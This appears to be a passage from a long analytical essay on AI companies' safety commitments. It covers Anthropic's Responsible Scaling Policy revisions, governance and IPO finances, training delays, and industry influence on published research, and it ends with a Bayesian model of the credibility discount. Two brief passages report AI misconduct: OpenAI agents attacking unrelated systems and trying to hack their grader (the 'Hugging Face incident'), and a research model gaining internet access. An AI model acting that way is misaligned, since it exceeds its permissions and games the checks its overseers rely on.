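Competition among the agencies affects safety investment in two opposing ways. Each agency invests more in safety than would maximise their joint profit, because an agency with fewer accidents takes business from the others. But competition also reduces their profits and leaves them less to invest, so total safety investment can fall. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety standard for the supplier never lowers this total, and that a moderate standard can even raise the industry's profits. A very strict one might drive the supplier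 out of the market.

Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks, and the main model has only one supplier, so it doesn't include a race between companies like Anthropic and OpenAI. Still, the mechanism should be stronger for catastrophes. A travel agency will pay to avoid embarrassing errors because it bears their cost, but most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill are not Anthropic's customers and pay it nothing to prevent one. A supplier that cared only about profit would ignore most of the benefit of prevention. Something other than the market therefore has to make it act, and Anthropic chose to bind itself with written commitments.

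### The promise to stop

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs, and set safeguards for each level. The company promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply with the safety procedures". It would test for dangerous abilities at least every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that counts better methods as well as more hardware. If a model came close to the next level before that level's safeguards existed, the company would stop training until they did.

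Two other clauses dealt with commercial pressure directly. Anthropic promised to manage its plans and finances so that it could support a pause. It also wrote in a footnote that the fact that other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", because it wanted to avoid a race to the bottom. The one exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that it threatened imminent catastrophe, in which case Anthropic would consult governments before loosening its rules.

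In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic welcomed the British government's interest in such policies and described the promise to pause as "perhaps the most notable aspect" of its own.

Version 2.0, of October 2024, kept the promise but added steps before it took effect. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and they were not ready, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If those failed, Anthropic would withdraw the model or delete its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and would pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough. The company added that such restrictions "should rarely be necessary".

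Anthropic also lengthened the maximum gap between full tests from three months to six, explaining that the shorter gap had led its teams to test often rather than well. That reason is sensible, but a new footnote matters more. Under it, if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own, because its models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. A year earlier, in 2023, Anthropic had accepted a rival's recklessness as an excuse only in an extreme emergency.

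Anthropic made two smaller changes in 2025. It had promised to define the tests for each level before training models at the level below. In March it dropped that promise, because dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat steps. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It also activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month. The company argued that, for the weapons risks in question, someone tricking a released model was a more likely danger than an employee stealing one. That may well be right, but the change was bound to look convenient because Anthropic made the standard easier to meet in the month it first applied.

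GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis of the policy, treats the original elements as continuing up to version 2.2. Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, broke with them. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says of the second, more demanding list, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

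Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are as good as theirs.

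Suppose that three companies are each a few weeks away from such a model, and that one of them is careless. Anthropic is not clearly ahead, and its competitors are not all safe, so neither promise applies. Anthropic could still choose to wait, but this part of the policy doesn't require it to. Commercial pressure is strongest in a close race with a careless rival, which is also the case most people worry about.

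The new version does add obligations. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. If the report covers models as capable as those just described and leaves out important details, at least one outside reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The company will also grade itself against goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, though it says these "are not hard commitments". The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four further revisions since February.

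In explaining the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments, but the test results were unclear. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but stronger models came out before the trial finished. Meanwhile, the federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards needed at the highest levels also looked impossible for one company to achieve, because the research organisation RAND had judged its own strictest security standard "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

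Anthropic also argues in the policy that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen". It also says that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels loosely enough to comply easily, but decided that this would betray the policy's purpose. That counts in its favour, because openly retreating from a commitment is better than keeping an empty one.

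Critics are less forgiving. Nathan Calvin objects to the change, and the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* dismisses Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did too as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will".

The policy's history gives the critics considerable support. In 2023 Anthropic considered the argument from rivals' behaviour and rejected it, but by 2026 it had made that argument the basis of the policy. On the other hand, the old policy did affect the company's actions. It led Anthropic to build classifiers, filters that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and the company found that it could afford the ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic gave up the stronger promise when it expected the next levels to cost far more. One would expect that timing whether the company was protecting its market or had honestly concluded that pausing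 alone would do no good.

### Who decides when profit and safety collide

Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer first judge whether the evidence on a model is good enough, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, both the board and the trust must also give explicit approval. This is a useful check, because a company under pressure would find that argument very tempting. But the board can change the policy after only consulting the trust, so the check depends on the board's willingness to keep it.

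The balancing duty of a public benefit corporation leaves the directors a lot of room. They can turn down a profitable release or approve a risky one, as long as they have weighed the interests of both the shareholders and the public. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the structure might cause some investors to discount the shares, because the company can lawfully put something ahead of their returns. Since the duty allows directors to sacrifice profit but doesn't require it, it matters a great deal who the directors are and who can remove or overrule them.

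The trust appoints four of the seven directors, which on paper should settle that, but the prospectus Anthropic filed in October 2026 makes the trust look weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company indefinitely through a special Class F share, and that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. The trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

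The people who can overrule Anthropic's trust have some of the largest personal stakes in the share price. They also include many of the people most frightened of AI, such as Evan Hubinger. The arrangement protects the company from outside shareholders who might want it to move faster, but it offers little protection if the founders and staff come to want that themselves.

The prospectus also shows how much of Anthropic's business depends on moving fast. As Mowshowitz reads it, the core of the plan is to "close the loop" by having AI build better AI, and Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. A month earlier, Amodei had written that the same process could outrun people's ability to control AI systems and must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". It is hard to see how a company can keep open the option of not pursuing it while telling shareholders that its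 business depends on going ahead. Mowshowitz adds that the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

Anthropic could survive a long pause, but its spending commitments would make one harder. By Mowshowitz's account, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing, which raised another $81 billion, and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. But it had also committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing power. At the third quarter's revenue of $16.8 billion, its sales would take about twelve years to add up to that amount. If revenue kept growing by 45 per cent a quarter, as it had just done, they would take about two years.

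Anthropic can afford a short delay under those commitments, because not all of the money is due at once and it can use the computers to serve existing customers while it holds back a new model. A long delay would be much riskier, because the contracts it has signed make sense only if the business grows very quickly. To keep its finances ready for a pause, as it promised in 2023, Anthropic would have to limit its commitments to what it could still pay if growth stopped.

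Since Anthropic's listing on 19 November, its share price has reacted every day to what the company does about safety. The listing also brought stricter disclosure. In the risk factors of its prospectus, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost it revenue. Because false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, the company's statements to investors about its sacrifices for safety deserve more weight than similar statements in an essay.

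### What the delays cost

Both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted delays in 2026. The longest that Anthropic has described was for Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, which it held back from February to June. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders cannot check the size of that lead, but Anthropic clearly lost revenue while customers could not buy a finished model.

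OpenAI's delays were shorter. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The two pauses took less than four weeks in total, and OpenAI did not wait for its rivals to pause too. This weakens the claim that no company can afford to pause alone. But the second pause followed a containment failure that OpenAI had to fix anyway, and a pause to fix a fault is easier to justify to investors than a pause over a danger that has not yet appeared.

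On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. This latest delay did not follow any particular incident. The company would use the time to improve its security and its alignment work, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by then. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, Anthropic gave up about half of any three-month lead it had over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over China.

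The developer did not give up anything it was already selling. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 had come out on 9 November, ten days before the listing. The cost will come later if its next model arrives after a rival's and customers switch, and it may be small if the security work would have delayed training anyway.

The sceptic at Tech Trenches raises the more basic problem that outsiders can't confirm the delay, because they never saw the original November date and will not see training begin. He still believes there was one, because the October prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". He objects that Anthropic described the delay to investors as a risk and then, once it had their money, to the public as leadership.

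The company's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day of Amodei's announcement, but the index provider MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day, which forced index funds to buy the stock. Attentive investors had also known about the delay for a month. The rise therefore does not establish that restraint is profitable or that the market thought the delay was for show. It does suggest that shareholders did not regard a six-week delay as a serious loss, though they might view a six-month delay differently.

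Anthropic's plans for its own research give a better idea of how far it will go alone. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable. Safety research is exempt, and the company decides which research counts as safety. Amodei also wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, so he would accept a wait four to six times as long if his rivals had to wait too. Part of that gap may exist because the 14-day rule is an experiment, but most of it is probably due to competition.

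### Why Amodei asks for joint restraint

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei's September 2026 essay, explains why he thinks slowing down is now worthwhile. When campaigners proposed a pause in 2023, he thought the extra time would be of little use. Models could not yet act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so he compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models a "gold mine" of evidence, and believes that even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

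Two developments had persuaded Amodei. The first was that AI was doing more of the work of building its successors, and progress had sped up sharply since the summer. The second was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had attacked systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

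The first step of his plan, which Anthropic took at once, is to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to its work. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify them. He considers stopping altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

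The case for acting together is that Anthropic would lose customers by slowing down alone, while the danger from other companies' models would remain. If all the leading companies slowed down by the same amount, each would keep its place and the whole world would get the extra time. Amodei says openly that coordinated pacing would provide time "without sacrificing commercial advantage" or America's lead. The travel agencies in Tsoy's model face a similar problem, since all of them would gain from more safety but none can arrange it alone.

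That reasoning is sound, but it also gives each company a respectable excuse to wait. Mowshowitz read the October prospectus as saying that, apart from taking in evaluators, Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The postponed training run shows that Anthropic did slow down on its own, at least for six weeks. The response from other companies was friendly but limited. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman agreed to take in evaluators, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, thought research was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could delay the public release of new capabilities instead. Delaying releases would not address the danger that worried Amodei most, because the OpenAI model behind the Hugging Face attack had not been released.

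Even companies willing to slow down together face a legal problem, because antitrust law exists to stop competitors from agreeing to compete less, and a joint slowdown is an agreement to delay better products. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, describes how companies could cooperate. They could test one another's models, report accidents to each other, share safety methods or computing power, or agree to pause development if a model crossed a danger threshold. He identifies the main antitrust concerns as restrictions on output, price fixing, dividing up the market and exchanging sensitive commercial information. An agreed pause most resembles a restriction on output. Sharing a method for detecting deceptive models is much easier to defend, because it need not limit what anyone sells.

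Felstead's central point is that legal uncertainty can prevent even lawful cooperation, because a company's lawyers may advise against a meeting that no court would have punished. Until 2024, the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines accepting that competitors sometimes need to work together and that consumers can benefit when they do. Anthropic asked that year for guidance on what AI companies may do together for safety. Felstead would like the agencies to provide it, and Congress to consider protections modelled on existing laws for information sharing and joint research.

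The suspicion of agreements among competitors that underlies antitrust law is reasonable here too. The American Conservative calls Amodei's plan a cartel and argues that heavy rules would burden new companies far more than established ones. A uniform limit on the pace of AI development also tends to keep the leading companies in front. The companies proposing the slowdown therefore should not write its terms, even though the danger is real.

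A statute would avoid much of the legal difficulty, because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It would also bind developers that refused to sign a voluntary agreement, which is why Amodei considers regulation of every American frontier company the most effective way to slow down. Karpf, one of his strongest critics, agrees in part. He thinks regulation can change which uses of a technology are profitable, but he objects to letting the industry police itself. A waiting period set by Congress would meet that objection as long as Congress, not Anthropic, decided how long it lasted and who could end it.

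## How company interests shape the research that gets published

If Congress set a waiting period for new models, it would need to know how dangerous the models were, and most of the evidence would come from the companies building them. Those companies hold the usage records and can study a model months before anyone else can use it.

David Deming, a labour economist at Harvard, studied how people use ChatGPT by working with OpenAI's economists on a very large sample of anonymised messages, which no university could have collected by itself. The Harvard Gazette (2025) quotes him as saying that people's habits were "more wholesome and practical" than he expected, and that the results were not a good story for anyone predicting huge productivity gains. Research that uses company data can therefore produce findings that do little to improve the company's image.

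Economic expertise is moving to the companies too. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired well-known academic economists, according to Exame's *Empresas de IA estão contratando os melhores economistas do mundo* (2026). Senior researchers at AI laboratories earn up to $925,000 a year, and they get better data and the attention of policymakers. Universities have been slow to study AI. In 2024 the National Bureau of Economic Research, which circulates much of American economics research, issued more papers on covid than on AI. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu has said he hopes the companies do not want economists only to promote their views or amplify the hype.

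### How true findings can mislead

A company can distort the scientific record without falsifying data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens at each stage of a study, mostly with examples from social media companies.

A company's interests can influence which questions its researchers study. Facebook produced a study arguing that users were more responsible than its algorithm for political polarisation, which turned attention away from the design of the product. A company can also avoid studying a question. Four Meta employees told Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data about children using its virtual reality headsets, and that the company had deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy.

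Outside researchers who want to ask their own questions depend on companies for data. Those who joined a data-sharing programme with Meta waited almost two years for it. They had already written several papers when someone discovered that the dataset was missing nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues see no sign that Meta did this on purpose, but a company has little reason to release data quickly or double-check it.

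Researchers also decide how strong the evidence must be. Scientists often call a result significant if chance alone would produce one as large less than 5 per cent of the time, and they require stronger evidence when a study tests many things at once. In a paper on how its platform benefits well-being, Meta used a looser threshold of 10 per cent. Its later project with academics, on the 2020 US election, used the stricter approach. People who left the platform cast 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump, a difference that chance would produce 1.5 per cent of the time. Correcting for multiple tests raised that probability to 7.6 per cent, and the team reported no significant effect. By the standard of the well-being paper, the same result would have counted as a significant effect on votes. The stricter test was the better one, and the contrast doesn't prove that anyone planned it. Still,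 someone who read only the two conclusions would think that the platform improves well-being but doesn't affect votes.

Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures while the election project was running, which reduced harmful content on its platforms. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution. Meta may have had good reasons to act during an election, but the journal's reviewers didn't know about the measures and needed to know about them.

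Finally, the company decides what to release. Facebook employees published a paper showing that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts. Facebook has presumably tried many other remedies, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper by its staff about a remedy that failed.

A small example with invented numbers shows how much this last step can do. Suppose that a company runs 20 honest studies, half of which flatter its product. It publishes nine of the ten flattering ones and three of the others. Readers see twelve papers, nine of them flattering, although the true balance was even. In general,

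published odds of a favourable result = true odds × (share of favourable studies published ÷ share of unfavourable studies published)

If half of a company's studies are favourable and it publishes those at three times the rate of the unfavourable ones, favourable studies will outnumber unfavourable ones three to one among those published. Readers can't correct for this unless they know how many studies the company didn't publish.

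### What medicine has measured

Medical researchers have spent decades measuring how sponsorship affects results. The best-known summary is a Cochrane review, a type of systematic survey that doctors rely on. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) gathered 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

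Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 76 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Only four papers covered harms, which was too few to draw a conclusion.

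Lundh and Lexchin's team also checked the quality of the studies' methods. Sponsored studies did as well as the others on most standard measures, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often, at 0.83 times the rate of other studies. A reader who checked only the methods would have missed this bias, which most misled people who read only the conclusions.

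Part of the gap may be innocent, because companies tend to pay for trials of products that they expect to work. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023) reduced this problem in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* by comparing effect sizes among trials of similar treatments, using 2,725 trials from 264 meta-analyses. Overall, commercial funding made no clear difference. But where the funder was likely to have influenced the trial directly, the benefit looked about 12 per cent larger on average (uncertainty range 3 to 21 per cent). They had planned this comparison in advance, but they want other researchers to confirm the result.

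If that result holds, who controls a study matters more than who pays for it, and sponsors usually keep control. In *Sponsors’ participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials*, Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche (2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials from *The Lancet* and found that academic authors had entered the data independently in only one. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, 92 per cent of trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, compared with 80 per cent of those funded partly by industry.

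The pattern looks stronger in nutrition. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses a survey of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable outcome were four to eight times higher when the manufacturer had paid for the study. None of the 16 intervention studies with only industry funding had an unfavourable result, while seven of the other 19 did.

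The point about control applies even more strongly to AI, since a developer's own staff often choose the question, hold the data, do the analysis and decide what to release. The numbers, however, do not apply to AI. The Cochrane team could compare sponsored studies with independent ones, but nobody outside OpenAI can run an independent study of ChatGPT's message logs. It is also harder to tell which results favour an AI developer, because an alarming result can help its policy campaigns and perhaps its sales.

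Medicine also has defences that technology research mostly lacks. Researchers register clinical trials in advance, so others can see which ones were never published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that journals publishing technology research typically don't ask for registration, and that they routinely waive ethics approval for company experiments while requiring it of universities. Disclosure of company funding is also patchy. Meta's research blog lists more than a thousand people the company has funded, but a search found only 472 publications in which independent academics acknowledged Meta's money.

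### The dispute over OpenAI's economists

Tom Cunningham left OpenAI's economic research team in September 2025, telling colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation, adds that at least one other member of the team had left in recent months. Anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had become wary of publishing work on economic harms such as job losses. They said it preferred positive findings, such as a report that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day.

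OpenAI's reporting line made the charge of self-censorship more plausible. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the company's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer and a veteran political strategist. The executive responsible for OpenAI's standing with governments therefore also oversaw its research on AI's economic effects.

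OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that OpenAI should talk about hard subjects but was "not just a research institution". He argued that people expect the company to take responsibility for the outcomes of AI because it puts AI into the world.

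Friedlander's answer only partly addresses the complaint, because a team can publish more papers and still hold back the awkward ones. Cunningham's message is good evidence of how the job felt to him, but it does not identify a finished study that the company buried. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, had already complained when he left in October 2024, writing that so many people reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him. That sounds more like the caution of a famous company than a plot to hide results, though either could keep bad news from the public.

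More specific allegations followed in spring 2026. In *AI Politics 13*, Saunders recounts a *New York Times* report by Jasmine Sun in which anonymous sources said that Lehane had killed or sidelined five projects. The projects concerned AI's environmental impact, the gender gap among ChatGPT users, the urban-rural divide, ChatGPT's influence on career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told Sun on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Saunders concedes that it may be too early for long-run forecasts about such a new technology.

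The gender project shows how hard it is to judge such a claim from outside. Deming's study with OpenAI had already reported that gender and geographic gaps in usage had narrowed or even vanished. If the company published that encouraging result and then dropped further work on the same gaps, its behavior would be consistent with selective publication. But a research manager might also drop a project because an earlier one had largely answered the question, and only internal records would show which happened.

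Sun's sources also described a rule that OpenAI would not publish anything about a problem until it had a solution. This makes sense for a security flaw, which attackers could exploit before engineers fix it, but much less sense for job losses, because early knowledge gives workers and governments time to prepare. The rule would also delay publication longest for problems that have no solution acceptable to the company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give asbestos and climate change as cases where companies knew of the harm early, had no remedy that would preserve their profits, and kept quiet for decades.

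Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has no blanket ban on bad news. In April 2026 it published a report that, according to Bleeding Edge AI's *2026 W16* (2026), estimated that 18 per cent of American jobs were at risk. In June OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to study its usage data, offering a $25,000 grant and $7,500 a month for an assistant. Its suggested questions included who is not benefiting from AI and how AI affects students' career preparation, which are similar to some of the projects Lehane had reportedly sidelined.

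The scheme lets researchers keep their independence in design and analysis, but they must coordinate publication through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review will ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Accuracy, privacy and legal compliance are reasonable conditions for access to people's data, but "appropriate context" could cover almost any objection to an unwelcome finding. Whether OpenAI uses it that way will depend on who carries out the review.

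### The Economic Index and the Anthropic Institute

Anthropic's best-known economic publication is its Economic Index, which tracks how people use AI tools around the world and across the economy. Anthropic's *Economics* describes the purpose of the team that produces the index as providing reliable data to guide policy. The team also funds research by outsiders.

In March 2026 two Anthropic economists, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, introduced a measure intended to give early warning of disruption in office work. They estimated which tasks in each occupation language models could do and which AI was already automating. Programmers, customer service staff, data entry workers and medical records specialists were among the most exposed, according to Banker's *Anthropic разработва система, която да следи дали AI застрашава офисните професии* (2026). But unemployment in the exposed occupations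 had not risen significantly since ChatGPT appeared. The only warning sign was an apparent slowdown in hiring people aged 22 to 25 for these jobs.

Dario Amodei has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much of white-collar work, so this result was inconvenient for the company's best-known argument, though it didn't refute a forecast about the future. Anthropic's later *Scenarios for our Economic Future*, based on a report by Anton Korinek and colleagues, was similarly balanced. In its scenarios, unemployment stays within its historical range even if AI doubles the normal rate of growth. Wages and job prospects for knowledge workers suffer only if the economy grows faster than it ever has.

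Anthropic has also published findings that reflect badly on its product. Saunders cites a paper about users who let Claude make personal decisions and later regretted it, and an experiment in which junior engineers who used Claude Code were not much faster at their tasks and understood the work less well. He regards the difference from OpenAI as real, but notes that Anthropic builds its brand partly on publishing bad results, and that one internal survey of its employees became public only through a leak.

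The economists now belong to the Anthropic Institute, which had about 30 people when it opened in March 2026, according to The Decoder. Korinek joined on leave from the University of Virginia, and Matt Botvinick joined to lead work on the rule of law. Zoë Hitzig, who had studied AI's economic effects at OpenAI, came to connect the economics to the training of models. Anthropic justified the Institute by saying it has access to information that only the builders of frontier systems have.

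On paper, this arrangement separates research from lobbying better than OpenAI's did, because Anthropic's Public Policy team has its own head. But Jack Clark runs the Institute as the company's Head of Public Benefit, so the decision to publish stays within the company. In its announcement, Anthropic promised candour but did not guarantee researchers the right to publish or give outsiders a say over what they release. It has accepted outside review for some of its Risk Reports on dangerous models, and could presumably do the same for the Institute's research.

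### Hiding harms or advertising dangers

Critics suspect developers both of hiding harms to protect sales, as Cunningham's complaint suggests, and of advertising dangers to impress customers or frighten lawmakers. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy "based on fear-mongering", eWeek reported.

A company that cared only about sales might publicise a finding that its model can break into banks, which implies that the model is powerful, and bury a finding that it makes users miserable, which implies that the product is bad. The company would still look honest about risk. Anthropic's experiment with junior engineers is therefore better evidence of candour than another report of alarming capabilities, because it makes Claude Code look less useful and describes no catastrophe that would worry lawmakers.

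A dated list of every study a company begins would do most to show whether it hides harms or advertises dangers. A company that hides harms will tend to abandon alarming studies, while one that advertises dangers will tend to abandon reassuring ones. Outside tests of the same models would also help, by showing whether independent researchers find more or less danger than the company reported. Release dates are also worth checking, since a scaremongering company would be expected to release its most frightening results shortly before important votes.

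Private statements are the other good source of evidence. Documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Meta revealed extensive internal research on harms such as Instagram's effect on teenagers' mental health, which supports the charge that companies hide such findings. Jacob Coxon's account supports a similar charge against AI companies, since he said that executives sounded calmer about extinction in the press than in private. His remark is hard to reconcile with the idea that they invent the danger, but it concerns their beliefs about future systems and offers little evidence of how they handle ordinary product research.

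### What reaches regulators

Companies may not dominate all the other ways that lawmakers and officials learn about AI. When a US agency considers a new rule, anyone can submit written comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected 2,664 substantive comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, checked its output against comments they had labelled by hand, and compared the results by type of organisation.

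Tran and colleagues found little sign in the comments that companies were overwhelming regulators with technical information, a tactic earlier scholars had warned could give companies control over rules. Universities, civil society groups, trade associations and government bodies cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses in comments of equal length. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the businesses' rate. Businesses relied mainly on websites, while the trade associations that represent them cited more law and government material. Tran and colleagues think this fits poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

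Businesses did not cite themselves unusually often. Just 38 commenters made 55 per cent of all the self-citations: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. But when businesses cited their own research, 64 per cent of it was in preprints, papers not yet peer reviewed, compared with 39 per cent for universities.

These figures are somewhat reassuring about one channel, but the business category includes many firms that do not develop AI, and a count of citations cannot show which comments changed an official's mind. Companies also reach officials through lobbyists and congressional hearings, where industry's share of witnesses tripled over a decade to 37 per cent while academics' share fell to 15 per cent, according to Stanford figures cited by Saunders. The count also credits a study to whoever cites it, even if someone else made it possible.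 If a university cited the research on ChatGPT usage, the evidence would be counted as coming from a university, even though the data and several of the economists came from OpenAI.

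## Why a warning loses force when its source wants something

People often trust a study's findings less when they learn that a company produced it or supplied its data, even if they see nothing wrong with the methods. The credibility discount is how much less weight listeners give a report because of what they think its source wants. Two simple models show that applying this discount is often sound reasoning, though it can feel like an insult to honest researchers. They also show that a source's interests can sometimes make people believe the source more.

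### One warning, three possible motives

Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a new AI model is dangerous in a particular way, and then hears a warning that it is. How much the lawmaker should raise that estimate depends on how likely the source was to warn if the danger is real, and how likely it was to warn if it isn't. The numbers below are invented.

Imagine 1,000 models like this one, of which 100 are dangerous. A university laboratory with nothing at stake would warn about 90 per cent of the dangerous models and about 5 per cent of the safe ones. That makes 90 correct warnings and 45 false ones, so a warning from the laboratory raises the lawmaker's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 10 to 67 per cent.

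Suppose the warning comes from a company that the lawmaker thinks wants to cause alarm, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its smaller rivals. The lawmaker expects it to warn about 95 per cent of the dangerous models but also 40 per cent of the safe ones. Only 95 of its 455 warnings would be correct, so a warning raises the lawmaker's estimate to 21 per cent, a credibility discount of 46 percentage points.

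A company that would lose sales by warning might warn about only half of the dangerous models, but it would hardly ever raise a false alarm, say for 1 per cent of the safe ones. Of its 59 warnings, 50 would be correct, so a model it warned about would have an 85 per cent chance of being dangerous, higher than if the warning came from the neutral laboratory.

In symbols, this is Bayes' rule:

odds after the warning = odds before × P(warning if danger is real) ÷ P(warning if it is not)

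The odds start at 1 to 9. The laboratory's warning multiplies them by 18, the alarm-seeking company's by about 2.4, and the reluctant company's by 50.

All three sources could have issued the same warning, word for word, so a developer's credibility depends on which motive listeners attribute to it. A frontier developer plausibly has both a commercial reason to avoid false alarms, which Leicht stresses, and a political reason to raise them, which David Sacks stresses. Leicht adds that it hardly matters whether the company really exaggerates. The arithmetic supports him, because even a company as careful as the university laboratory would move the lawmaker only to 21 per cent if the lawmaker thought it was an alarm-seeker.

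Most listeners will be unsure which kind of company they are dealing with. If a lawmaker thinks the two motives equally likely, the correct estimate after a warning is 28 per cent, much closer to the 21 per cent for an alarm-seeking company than to the 85 per cent for a reluctant one. Alarm-seeking companies issue far more warnings, so hearing one raises the probability that the company is an alarm-seeker from 50 to 89 per cent. Even a 10 per cent suspicion beforehand would lower the estimate after a reluctant company's warning from 85 per cent to 55. Opponents can therefore weaken a developer's warnings by making it plausible that the developer has an agenda, without having to prove it.

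A company that loses money by warning will fail to report half of the real dangers, so its silence is less reassuring. If it stays silent, the lawmaker should still put the chance of danger at about 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if the university laboratory had stayed silent.

### How much a biased source can convey

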